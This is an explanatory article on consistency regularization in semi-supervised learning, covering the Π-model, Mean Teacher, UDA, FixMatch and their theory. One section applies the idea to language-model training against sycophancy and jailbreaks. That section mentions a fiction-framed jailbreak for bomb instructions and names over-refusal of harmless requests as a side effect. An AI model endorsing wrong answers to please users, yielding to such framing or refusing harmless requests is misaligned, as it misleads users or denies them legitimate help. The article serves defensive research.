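# Lessons from semi-supervised consistency regularization for robust language model behaviour

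## What consistency regularization is

Consistency regularization is a machine learning technique that trains a model to give the same output when its input changes in a way that should not matter. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after the image is shifted by two pixels. If a classifier labels it "cat" before the shift and "dog" after, at least one output is wrong, and a training procedure can detect this without a label for the photograph. Researchers developed the technique in the 2010s to train classifiers when they had few labelled examples. Since 2024, several groups have applied the same idea to language models, usually calling it consistency training, to stop a user's stated opinion or role-play from changing how a model responds.

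### Learning from unlabelled examples

Supervised learning needs a correct answer, or label, for every training example. Labels can be expensive, while unlabelled data usually costs little. In medicine, for example, a single label may require slow work by several experts (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning*). Semi-supervised learning trains on both labelled and unlabelled data, and the labelled part is often only 1 to 10% of the total (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020, *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*).

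Unlabelled images can only help if the data has some structure. Most methods rely on the cluster assumption, that inputs of the same class form dense groups with few inputs between them. The decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one class to another, should then run through the sparse regions between groups. A small, realistic change to an input will rarely move it into another group, so the prediction should stay the same. Penalising any change in the prediction pushes the boundary out of the dense groups, and a handful of labels is then enough to identify the class of each group. Yang and colleagues warn that where the assumption fails, unlabelled data can make a classifier worse than one trained on labelled data alone.

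The change to the input, called an augmentation or perturbation, has to preserve the correct answer, at least with high probability, and which changes do so depends on the task. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) randomly mirrored the photographs in one dataset, since a mirrored horse is still a horse, but used small shifts without mirroring on a dataset of house numbers.

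### The loss

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018), in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, write the loss for this family of methods as

$$L = \sum_{\text{labelled } (x,y)} \ell_{\text{CE}}(x, y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{all } x} \ell_{\text{cons}}(x)$$

The first sum compares predictions with labels. The second covers every example, labelled or not, and measures how much the predictions on two versions of the same input differ. λ sets the weight of the second sum.

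CE stands for cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the cross-entropy between a target distribution $p$ and a prediction $q$ is $H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$. When the target is a single correct class, this reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that class. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is about 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and about 0.69 if it is 0.5.

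Disagreement needs a measure too. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it matters which distribution comes first. It also equals the cross-entropy $H(p,q)$ minus a quantity that depends on $p$ alone, so if $p$ does not move, lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. The early methods mostly used the plain squared difference between the two sets of probabilities, which Laine and Aila found slightly but consistently better than cross-entropy.

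The designer of such a method chooses the perturbation, what has to agree (final predictions or something inside the network), how to measure disagreement, and which side of the comparison stays fixed while the other learns to match it. The fixed side, which supplies the target, is the teacher and the other is the student, though both may be the same network.

A stop-gradient holds one side of the comparison fixed. A network learns by computing the gradient, which shows how each of its internal numbers (its weights) should change to reduce the loss. With a stop-gradient, the network still produces the target, but the gradient computation treats the target as a constant, so only the student's side affects how the weights change. Gong, Wang and Liu (2020) suggest in *AlphaMatch* that this works better in practice because information then passes only from the original input to the perturbed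 one. They add that nobody has a complete theory of why it helps.

### Why agreement alone cannot teach a task

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. On a photograph it predicts (0.8, 0.2), and on a shifted copy (0.5, 0.5). The KL divergence from the first prediction to the second is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 \approx 0.19$$

A second model that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every picture has zero divergence, so it scores better than the first model on the consistency term, although it has learned nothing. A model that outputs "cat" with total certainty for every picture also gets zero.

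A label changes the ranking. If the photograph is labelled as a cat, the first model has a cross-entropy loss of 0.22 on the original and a consistency loss of 0.19, for a total of 0.42 when λ is 1. The second has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 and no consistency loss. But once λ rises above about 2.4 in this example, the useless second model has the lower total loss again. So a method needs labels, or some substitute for them, and must keep the consistency term from outweighing them.

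### Three methods and their targets

Laine and Aila's Π-model is about the simplest version of consistency regularization. It passes each image through the network twice, with different random shifts and different dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. A consistency term in the loss penalises the squared difference between the two predictions. Each prediction is the target for the other, and training changes both. The model was tested on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with labels for 4,000 of the 50,000 training images. It cut the error rate to 12.36%, from 34.85% for training on the labels alone. The weight on the consistency term had to rise slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data. When it rose too fast, the network got stuck in a solution that did not classify anything meaningfully.

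A target that comes from a single noisy pass is noisy. The second method, temporal ensembling, replaces it with a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. After each pass through the data (an epoch), the stored average $Z$ becomes $\alpha Z + (1-\alpha) z$, where $z$ is the newest prediction and $\alpha$ was set to 0.6, with a correction for the early epochs when there is little to average. Because the target is stored, it stays fixed during the update, and each image needs only one pass per epoch, which makes training about twice as fast. The error on CIFAR-10 barely fell, to 12.16%, but on the house numbers with 500 labels it fell from 6.65% to 5.12%.

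The drawback is that each target changes only once per epoch, which is slow on a large dataset. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, moved the averaging from the predictions to the weights. Their teacher is a second copy of the network that never learns by gradient. After every training step its weights $\theta'$ become

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

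where $\theta_t$ are the student's current weights. With α at 0.999, the value for most of training, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step. On the house numbers with only 250 labels, labels alone gave an error of 27.77%, their version of the Π-model 9.69%, and Mean Teacher 4.35%. With all 73,257 labels the Π-model and Mean Teacher tied at 2.50%. A better teacher is worth most, it seems, when there is little else to learn from. The advantage was not universal either: on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a similar network, Mean Teacher's 12.31% was no improvement on temporal ensembling.

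### Three kinds of collapse

Collapse here means that training satisfies the agreement objective while the outputs become useless. This can happen in three quite different ways.

One is the constant answer of the cats-and-dogs example. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, note that when training can change both sides of a comparison, mapping every input to the same point achieves the lowest possible loss. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that training readily reaches that solution. They trained a network without labels to produce matching outputs for two distorted versions of each photograph, then tested how well a simple classifier could sort photographs into 1,000 classes from those outputs. With a stop-gradient on the target, the accuracy was 67.7%. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing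 else, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and the accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing.

A stop-gradient alone is not enough to prevent collapse. Chen and He also used a predictor, a small extra network on the student's side, and removing it also brought accuracy down to 0.1%. Their method uses each view in turn as the target, and without a predictor the two halves of the loss add up to the same gradient direction as if there were no stop-gradient. The method did not need a slow-moving teacher. Yao and colleagues add that a stop-gradient changes the path that training takes but does not remove the constant solution from the loss, so long runs can still occasionally collapse. Labels protect semi-supervised methods more directly, because a constant answer gets most of them wrong.

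Labels protect less well against the second kind, self-reinforced error, which the literature calls confirmation bias. The model makes a wrong prediction on an unlabelled example, trains on that prediction as a target, and becomes more confident in it. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied this in methods that use a model's own predictions as labels. With 500 labelled images in CIFAR-10 and batches of 100, each batch contains on average one image with a trustworthy label, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the model. To counter this, they set a minimum number of labelled images per batch and blended pairs of images to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

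Stop-gradients don't help with this problem, since a wrong target that stays fixed is still wrong. Slow-moving teachers do help, because averaging over many versions of a network cancels mistakes that only some of them make, though not mistakes they all share. Ouali and colleagues observe that over a long enough run, the teacher's weights converge to the student's, and the student's bias carries over to the teacher.

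The third kind, lost capability, hardly arises for a classifier with a single task, but training a language model to match a set of responses on one task can damage its performance on others, particularly if the responses came from a weaker model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) call this capability staleness in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They found good evidence of it in one set of experiments, where the old responses came from a much weaker model, and mixed evidence in another. The natural safeguard is to take the target responses from the model that is about to be trained. Another is to mix in ordinary instructions with the model's own answers to them.

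### From images to prompts

For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a written response. The clean prompt contains only the request and corresponds to the lightly changed image. The wrapped prompt adds a cue that should not change the response to the same request, and it corresponds to the distorted image.

Two faults, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks, fit this description closely. Sycophancy is giving the answer a user appears to want instead of the one the model would otherwise give. For example, a model that adds correctly when asked directly may endorse a wrong sum after the user says they like it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked directly, for instance by presenting bomb-making instructions as realistic fiction. In both cases the model can already give the better response, but the added text leads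 it to give a different one. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) uses this existing ability in a method called BCT, which trains a model on its own answers to prompts without the added text and needs no correct labels.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier input | Lightly changed image | Clean prompt |
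| Harder input | Heavily distorted image | Wrapped prompt |
| What must agree | Class probabilities | The response, or the model's internal activations |
| Measure | Squared difference or KL divergence | Cross-entropy on the words of the response, or squared distance between activations |
| Fixed side | Often the teacher's current prediction | Usually a response or activations from the model before this training |
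| Anchor | A few labels | The model's earlier training |

The risks are different in the last two rows. If the model writes its target responses before training starts, the targets cannot drift towards a constant, and because they differ from prompt to prompt, no single answer will match them all. This is stronger protection than a stop-gradient on a target that the network recomputes at every step, but it weakens if the targets resemble one another. Irpan and colleagues built their jailbreak training set from requests that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped, so every target is a refusal, and a model that refused everything would come close to satisfying the objective. The likely symptom is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests that merely look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

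The analogy with semi-supervised learning is weaker for the anchor. A label comes from outside the model and can conflict with its output, whereas earlier training supplies only the model's current response to the clean prompt, right or wrong. Consistency training against sycophancy can therefore make a model repeat its own factual errors more steadily, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe. They avoided this by keeping only the prompts on which the model's original behaviour was safe, so their choice of data still relied on an outside judgement of good behaviour.

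## Unsupervised data augmentation and the choice of perturbation

The early methods changed their inputs only slightly, with small shifts, mirroring and dropout. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, kept much the same loss but replaced these perturbations with heavy, task-specific augmentations that other researchers had developed for labelled data. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, their method, UDA, had an error rate of 4.32%, compared with 17.41% for the Π-model on the same type of network.

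### The loss and the perturbations

Each training step uses a small batch of labelled examples and a larger batch of unlabelled ones (64 and 448 for CIFAR-10). For each unlabelled example $x$, a stop-gradient holds the network's prediction fixed as the target, and training moves its prediction on an augmented copy $\hat{x}$ towards that target. The full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}\sim q(\hat{x}\mid x)}\Big[H\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot\mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot\mid \hat{x})\big)\Big]$$

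where $y^*$ is the correct label, $q$ is the augmentation and $\tilde\theta$ marks the fixed side. The weight λ was 1 in most experiments. For images, the target comes from a cropped and flipped copy, since the labelled images get the same light treatment. Later work on a method called FixMatch tested this pairing of a weak and a strong change in detail.

For images, UDA's strong change is RandAugment, which applies a few standard operations at random, such as rotating, shearing, changing the contrast or inverting the colours. In the original *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019), the user sets only the number of operations per image and one shared strength. That leaves about 100 combinations to try, whereas an earlier automated method searched about $10^{32}$. UDA's version draws two operations from a list of 15, gives each a random strength and applies each with probability one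 half. It needs no search, so it needs no labels to guide one. Cubuk and colleagues also found that larger networks and larger training sets both did better with heavier distortion.

For text, UDA mostly uses back-translation, in which one model translates an English review into French, for example, and another translates it back. The models sample each word from a probability distribution, and a temperature setting controls how often they pick an unlikely one. Every paraphrase of a sentence is identical at temperature 0, while those produced at temperature 1 were very varied but barely readable. Settings between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best.

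Back-translation gives little control over which words survive, which is a problem when a few keywords determine the topic of a text. For DBPedia, a topic classification dataset, Xie and colleagues therefore replaced individual words according to their TF-IDF score, which is high for a word that is frequent in one text and rare in the others. Word $x_i$ changes with probability

$$\min\!\left(\frac{p\,\big(C-\text{TFIDF}(x_i)\big)}{Z},\; 1\right)$$

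where $C$ is the highest score in the text, $Z$ is the average of $C-\text{TFIDF}$ over its words, and $p$ was 0.7. The top keyword never changes, and a word with an average score changes 70% of the time. The replacements are mostly uninformative words too, so that they do not suggest a new topic.

### Masking, sharpening, annealing and filtering

UDA adds four techniques to this basic procedure, including confidence masking and sharpening. Confidence masking leaves an unlabelled example out of the loss unless the target gives some class a probability above a threshold, 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet. Sharpening makes the target more extreme by dividing the network's raw scores by 0.4 before they become probabilities, so a target of (0.8, 0.2) becomes about (0.97, 0.03). Together, these two techniques keep the model from settling on (0.5, 0.5) for everything, since such a prediction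 never becomes a target, but a confident prediction can still become a target when it is wrong.

A network can memorise a few labelled examples long before it has learned much from millions of unlabelled ones. To prevent this, UDA uses training signal annealing, which drops a labelled example from the loss whenever the model gives its correct class a probability above a ceiling. The ceiling rises during training from $1/K$, for $K$ classes, to 1. In the slowest schedule, the ceiling for five classes is about 0.27 halfway through. On Yelp-5, which asks for the star rating of a review, this schedule reduced the error from 50.81% without annealing to 41.35%, with 2,500 labels and 6 million unlabelled reviews. Xie and colleagues report an error of 50.80% for training on the labels alone, so without annealing the consistency term seems to have contributed nothing here.

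The last technique, domain filtering, lets UDA use unlabelled data from other sources. A baseline classifier trained on the task's own data labels a large outside collection, and UDA keeps the examples in each class on which the classifier is most confident.

### Results

The best-known result is on IMDb, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. With 20 labelled reviews, UDA reached an error of 4.20%. The best earlier system had 4.32% with 25,000 labels. Much of the credit belongs to BERT, a language model pre-trained on unlabelled text, as the error rates from different starting points show:

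| Starting point | 20 labels only | 20 labels with UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| BERT, base size | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT, large size | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| BERT, large, trained further on unlabelled reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

UDA helped however the model was initialized, but a model trained with UDA from random weights still misclassified a quarter of the reviews. Five-way star ratings were harder to predict. On Yelp-5, the lowest error with 2,500 labels was 32.08%, compared with 29.32% for BERT trained on all 650,000 labels.

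IMDb may also be an unusually favourable case. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* (Shi, Tonolini and colleagues, 2023) compares five later or related methods, using back-translation as the augmentation. Performance is measured by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. With 20 IMDb labels, all five methods beat training on the labels alone by 7 to 11 points. With 40 labels on SST-2, a set of shorter film review excerpts, four of the five scored between 37 and 43, while training on the labels alone scored 74.7. Shi and colleagues suspect that the low scores came from confirmation bias caused by having so few labels.

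On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, UDA's error was 5.43%, compared with 5.36% for the same network trained on all 50,000 labels with only cropping and flipping. Also with 250 labels, Mean Teacher had an error of 47.32%, and virtual adversarial training, which uses optimisation to find the small change that most affects the prediction, had an error of 36.03%. But UDA needed a lot of unlabelled images, and its error rose to 35.41% with 5,000 of them instead of 50,000.

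On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, unsupervised data augmentation raised accuracy with 10% of the labels from 58.84% to 68.78%. Both figures include RandAugment, so the difference comes from the unlabelled images and not just from better augmentation of the labelled ones. With all the labels, plus 1.3 million filtered images from another collection, the gain was much smaller, from 78.43% to 79.05%.

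These benchmarks are much easier now. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, put a simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a pre-trained vision model whose weights they left unchanged, and got 91.7% on CIFAR-10 from limited labels. On six harder datasets, fine-tuning pre-trained models on the labels alone often matched methods that also used unlabelled images. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*, found that pre-trained vision-language models performed better in nearly all cases, except on low-resolution data or data without clear semantic structure. Pre-training now provides much of the benefit that UDA got from unlabelled data. The choice of perturbation still matters because it determines which changes a model learns to ignore.

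### Valid, varied and targeted changes

Xie and colleagues give three reasons for preferring strong augmentation to simple noise. A good augmentation is valid, meaning that the changed example keeps its correct label. It is also more varied than random noise, which stays close to the original example, whereas a paraphrase or a heavily distorted photograph can be far from it. Finally, it is targeted, meaning that it supplies knowledge about the task that a few labels cannot, such as the fact that the colours in a photograph rarely determine what object it shows.

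Their main evidence is a comparison of error rates with all the labels and with few labels plus unlabelled data:

| Dataset | Augmentation | All labels | Few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 or 4,000 labels) | Crop and flip | 5.36% | 10.94% |
| | Cutout (hides a square patch) | 4.42% | 5.43% |
| | RandAugment | 4.23% | 4.32% |
| Yelp-5 (650,000 or 2,500 labels) | None | 38.36% | 50.80% |
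| | Switchout (random word replacement) | 37.24% | 43.38% |
| | Back-translation | 36.71% | 41.35% |

The order is the same in both columns, and the differences are larger when labels are scarce. Xie and colleagues conclude that the augmentations that work best in supervised learning will also work best for consistency training. They base this on only two datasets, and a wider comparison found otherwise. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*, tried ten text augmentations on 11 tasks with ten labels per class. Changes to individual words generally did best in supervised training, whereas back-translation gave the most consistent gains with unlabelled data.

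Large changes to an example add variety but risk altering its label. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, measured how close augmented images stay to the original data and how varied they are, and found that the two measures together predict how well an augmentation works, but neither does alone. For text, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, checked a tenth of their augmented examples by hand. Back-translation kept the label in 98 to 99% of cases, but about 80% of its output was duplicates. Inserting or replacing words kept the label in 95 to 97% of cases, and paraphrasing with a large language model always kept it. How well back-translation preserves meaning also depends heavily on the translation system. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing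 in the LLM era*, scored the similarity in meaning between original and back-translated sentences at 0.87 for the commercial system DeepL and 0.48 for the MarianMT family of models.

Whether a change is valid depends on the task, as with Laine and Aila's mirroring. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) describes removing two operations from RandAugment for photographs of house numbers: rotation, because a rotated 6 can look like a 9, and sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the picture can look like a 3. UDA's list includes both operations, yet its error on house numbers with 250 labels was only 2.72%, so a few bad changes are evidently tolerable. By contrast, all nine augmentations that Chen and colleagues tried with unlabelled data lowered the score on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A paraphrase usually preserves meaning, but it can easily correct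 a grammatical mistake. The same issue arises with wrapped prompts. A language model can safely ignore a user's wrong guess at a sum, but a fact that the user adds about their situation may change the right response.

### Random words instead of paraphrases

Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, questioned whether UDA needs clever augmentation. They gave each word a 30% chance of being replaced by one drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, which often makes the text ungrammatical. On IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews, with ten labels per class and BERT as the starting point, random replacement did as well as back-translation or better.

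In their fourth classification task, the model reads sentences from a clinical trial report and decides whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. UDA with back-translation scored 7.5 F1 points below training on the labels alone, while random replacement scored 6 points above it. Lowell and colleagues point out that the translation models had not been trained on scientific writing. A bad translation could easily lose the word that shows whether the outcome rose or fell, though they did not check the paraphrases for this.

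These results are evidence that augmented examples don't have to look realistic, and they fit better with the idea that examples should be valid and varied. A long review usually contains many signs of the writer's opinion, so it can lose 30% of its words and keep its label. The evidence is less clear for news topics. On AG News, Chen and colleagues got 78.8% accuracy with no augmentation, 82.1% with back-translation and 74.1% with TF-IDF word replacement, but they used only three random samples of labels and the error margins overlap widely.

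Random replacement did worse on tasks that label every word, such as marking the names of people and places. Replacing a name with a random word usually changes the correct label. Lowell and colleagues got better results when they used BERT to generate plausible substitutes. On a set of medical abstracts, though, UDA with unlabelled data lowered the score by 3.4 points with BERT's substitutes and by 6.3 with random ones, perhaps because non-experts labelled the training data and doctors labelled the test data.

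Lowell and colleagues also tried the consistency term without unlabelled data, by repeating the few labelled examples and training the model to make the same prediction for each one and its perturbed copies. In classification, this produced between 20% and 48% of the gain from the full unlabelled set, excluding back-translation on the clinical trials. The 48% was on Amazon reviews, where the labelled examples were less than 0.001% of the data. So part of UDA's benefit is ordinary regularization, because a model that has to give the same answer after the input loses a third of its words cannot rely on one or two of them. The rest of the benefit depends on unlabelled examples.

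### Why agreement can produce correct answers

Xie and colleagues use a graph to explain the benefit of augmentation. Every possible input is a point, and a link joins two points if augmentation can turn one into the other. They assume that augmentation never changes the correct label, that it only produces inputs that could occur in the unlabelled data, and that it is reversible. Under these assumptions, a chain of links can never lead from one class to another. If a model gives the same answer at both ends of every link, one labelled example determines its answer for every input that a chain connects to that example.

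Take six images of handwritten digits. A, B and C are sixes, and D, E and F are nines. A slight tilt turns A into B, and a change of contrast turns B into C. The same two changes link F to E and E to D:

$$A - B - C \qquad\qquad D - E - F$$

Suppose only A and F have labels. Augmenting the labelled images alone would teach the model the labels of B and E, their direct neighbours. Consistency training on the unlabelled images extends the labels one link further, to C and D, so the model classifies all six images correctly. Without the augmentations, each image would need its own label.

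Now add rotation by 180 degrees, which turns C into D. The two groups become one chain:

$$A - B - C - D - E - F$$

A model that agrees across all five links gives all six images the same answer, so it gets three wrong. A model that fits both labels must break at least one link. The correct solution breaks only the link between C and D. A model that calls A a six and everything else a nine also fits both labels and breaks only one link, but it gets B and C wrong. There are five solutions that fit both labels and break only one link, one for each link. If every link has the same weight, the correct solution has the same loss as the other four.

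In practice nobody chooses one label per group, because the labelled examples are a random sample. If group $i$ contains a fraction $P_i$ of the data, the chance that a new example falls in a group that none of $m$ labels has reached is

$$\sum_i P_i\,(1-P_i)^m$$

With two random labels, the chance is 1/4 for the two groups of three, since both labels may land in the same group. For six unconnected images it is $(5/6)^2$, or about 0.69. With $m$ labels, no term in the sum can exceed $1/(em)$, where $e$ is about 2.72, so for $k$ groups about $k/(e\varepsilon)$ labels are enough to bring the chance below $\varepsilon$. A more varied augmentation links more inputs into fewer groups, so fewer labels are enough.

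### The expansion condition

This argument leaves no room for wrong targets or bad links. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, allow for both. They start from an existing classifier that labels the unlabelled data with some mistakes, then train a new one to fit those pseudo-labels while also agreeing with itself under augmentation. Two inputs are neighbours if augmentation can bring them to the same point or very nearly so. Write $\mathcal{N}(V)$ for all the neighbours of a set of inputs $V$, and $P_i(V)$ for the share of class $i$ that lies in $V$. The class satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if every set $V$ with $P_i(V)\le a$ has

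$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \;\ge\; \min\{\,c\,P_i(V),\; 1\,\}$$

In other words, every small part of a class has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times its own size.

Suppose the existing classifier mislabels 10% of a class and $c$ is 6. The neighbours of the mislabelled examples then make up at least 60% of the class, so at least 50% of the class is correctly labelled but next to a mistake. A new model that agrees across neighbours cannot keep the wrong answers on the 10% without spreading them to the 50%, and it would then contradict far more pseudo-labels than if it corrected the mistakes.

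The theorem makes this precise. If $G_{\text{pl}}$ is the existing classifier and $\hat{G}$ is the one that minimises the combined loss, then

$$\text{Err}(\hat{G}) \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is an upper limit on the share of inputs whose true class some allowed augmentation can change. The theorem needs $c$ to be above 3 and the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of each class. With 10% wrong pseudo-labels, $c=6$ and $\mu=0.1\%$, the new error is at most about 4.2%. If $\mu$ is 5%, the bound is 16%, so there is no longer any guarantee of an improvement. Stronger augmentation enlarges the neighbourhoods and so raises $c$, but once it starts turning sixes into nines it raises $\mu$ too.

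*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) uses a similar condition to explain why a model can outperform the pseudo-labels it learned from, and tests whether the condition holds in practice. This is difficult to check because expansion is a property of all the inputs that could occur, not of the training set. Training images are usually so far apart that their neighbourhoods do not overlap. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with an image generator. For images that a classifier got wrong, they could find correctly classified neighbours among the images the generator could produce, but the nearest of 100,000 training images were much further away. The network has to make up for these gaps by treating similar images similarly.

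Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that theories of this kind must also account for the model's inductive biases. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to produce similar internal descriptions for two versions of one input and different descriptions for different inputs. They proved that when the augmented versions of different inputs never overlap, no useful guarantee can be based only on the augmentations and the loss. In a small artificial example, a linear model reached 99.5% accuracy on the eventual task, while a two-layer network with the same augmentations and a lower loss reached 74.1%. UDA uses labels, so the proof does not apply to it directly, but its IMDb results fit the argument. With the same 20 labels and paraphrasing method, the error was 25.23% when training started from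 random weights and 5.45% when it started from the smaller BERT.

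## FixMatch, confidence thresholds and collapse

UDA added masking, sharpening and an annealing schedule to its consistency loss. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) removed most of this in *FixMatch* and got lower error rates in most of their comparisons. FixMatch keeps UDA's pairing of a weak and a strong augmentation, but its target is a pseudo-label, a single predicted class used as if it were the correct label. Because the method has so few parts, Sohn and colleagues could change them one at a time, and some of the changes made training collapse.

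### The algorithm

As in UDA, each training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones, and the labelled images contribute an ordinary cross-entropy loss. Each unlabelled image $u$ goes through four steps:

1. The network predicts class probabilities $q$ for a weakly augmented copy $\alpha(u)$, made with a random horizontal flip and a shift of up to 12.5%.
2. If the largest probability in $q$ is below a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.95, the image adds nothing to the loss.
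3. Otherwise, the class with the largest probability becomes the pseudo-label $\hat q$.
4. The network predicts again for a strongly augmented copy $\mathcal{A}(u)$, and training moves this second prediction towards the pseudo-label.

The full loss is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\alpha(x_b))\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big]\;H\big(\hat q_b,\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

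where $p_b$ is the correct label of $x_b$, $B$ is 64, $\mu$ is 7 and $\lambda$ is 1. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The same network is both teacher and student. Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *DoubleMatch*, an extension of FixMatch, write out the stop-gradient on the weak view that separates the two roles.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the weak view of a photograph. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so "cat" becomes the pseudo-label. On the strong view the network gives "cat" only 0.60, so the loss is $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$, and training raises that probability. If the top class gets only 0.90 on the weak view of a second photograph, FixMatch drops that photograph, however much its two views disagree. FixMatch doesn't check whether the first photograph shows a cat, so if it shows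 a dog, the loss is still 0.51 and training strengthens the mistake.

The average includes dropped images, so if only 45 of the 448 images pass, the unlabelled term has about a tenth of the weight it has when they all pass. Few images pass early in training, so the term starts small and grows by itself. Sohn and colleagues think this may be why they did not have to raise $\lambda$ gradually, whereas Laine and Aila did raise it gradually.

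The strong augmentation is either RandAugment or CTAugment, followed by Cutout. CTAugment adjusts the strength of each distortion during training. It distorts labelled images and favours the strengths at which the network's prediction stays close to the label.

### Benchmark results

Sohn and colleagues ran the earlier methods again in their own code, with the same network. The error rates on CIFAR-10 were:

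| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, with CTAugment | 64.53% | 41.92% | 13.64% |
| Pseudo-labels without a strong view | not run | 49.78% | 16.09% |
| Mean Teacher | not run | 32.32% | 9.19% |
| UDA | 29.05% | 8.82% | 4.88% |
| FixMatch with CTAugment | 11.39% | 5.07% | 4.31% |

FixMatch had an accuracy of 94.93% with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40. Its lead over UDA with 250 labels may partly reflect the implementation, since Xie and colleagues reported an error rate of 5.43% for UDA using their own code. The 40-label results also vary a lot between random seeds. Five runs on the same 40 labels had error rates from 5.46% to 13.32%.

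Like UDA's, these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The ablations, in which Sohn and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, are more useful for understanding collapse.

### Why the two views must differ

The ablations used one set of 250 labels, on which the standard method had an error rate of 4.84%. Three of them changed the augmentation on one side of the comparison:

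| View that supplies the target | View that learns to match it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | 95.16% accuracy |
| Strong | Strong | Diverged early in training |
| Unchanged image | Strong | Overfitted the guessed labels |
| Weak | Weak | Peaked at 45% accuracy, then fell to 12% |

Random guessing would give 10%, so the last version lost nearly everything it had learned. The loss included the 250 correct labels throughout training, so having a few labels does not always prevent collapse.

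A likely reason is that two weak views of an image are nearly the same picture. An image counts towards the loss only if the network's prediction for the first view has a confidence of at least 0.95. The second view will usually get nearly the same prediction, so the loss is about $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$, a tenth of the loss in the cat example. Training on such images teaches the network little about the task and mostly makes it more certain of what it already predicts. The Π-model also compares two weak views. It did not collapse in the same set of experiments, but its error rate with 250 labels was 54.26%.

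The other two failures probably have different causes. Strong augmentation makes an image harder to classify, so pseudo-labels computed from strongly augmented images are wrong more often, and those errors enter training from the start. If the image is not augmented, the model computes its pseudo-label from the same pixels every time, which makes the label easier to memorise.

Removing either Cutout or CTAugment from the strong view raised the error rate from 4.84% to 6.15%. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) offers a theoretical account of why FixMatch helps, using a simplified setting in which most images show several features of their class and some show only one. Both FixMatch and training on labels alone classify the images with several features perfectly. On the images with one feature, training on labels alone is right about half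 the time and FixMatch is right nearly always. Strong augmentation plausibly contributes to this, because if Cutout hides the wheels of a car, the network has to recognise the car by something else.

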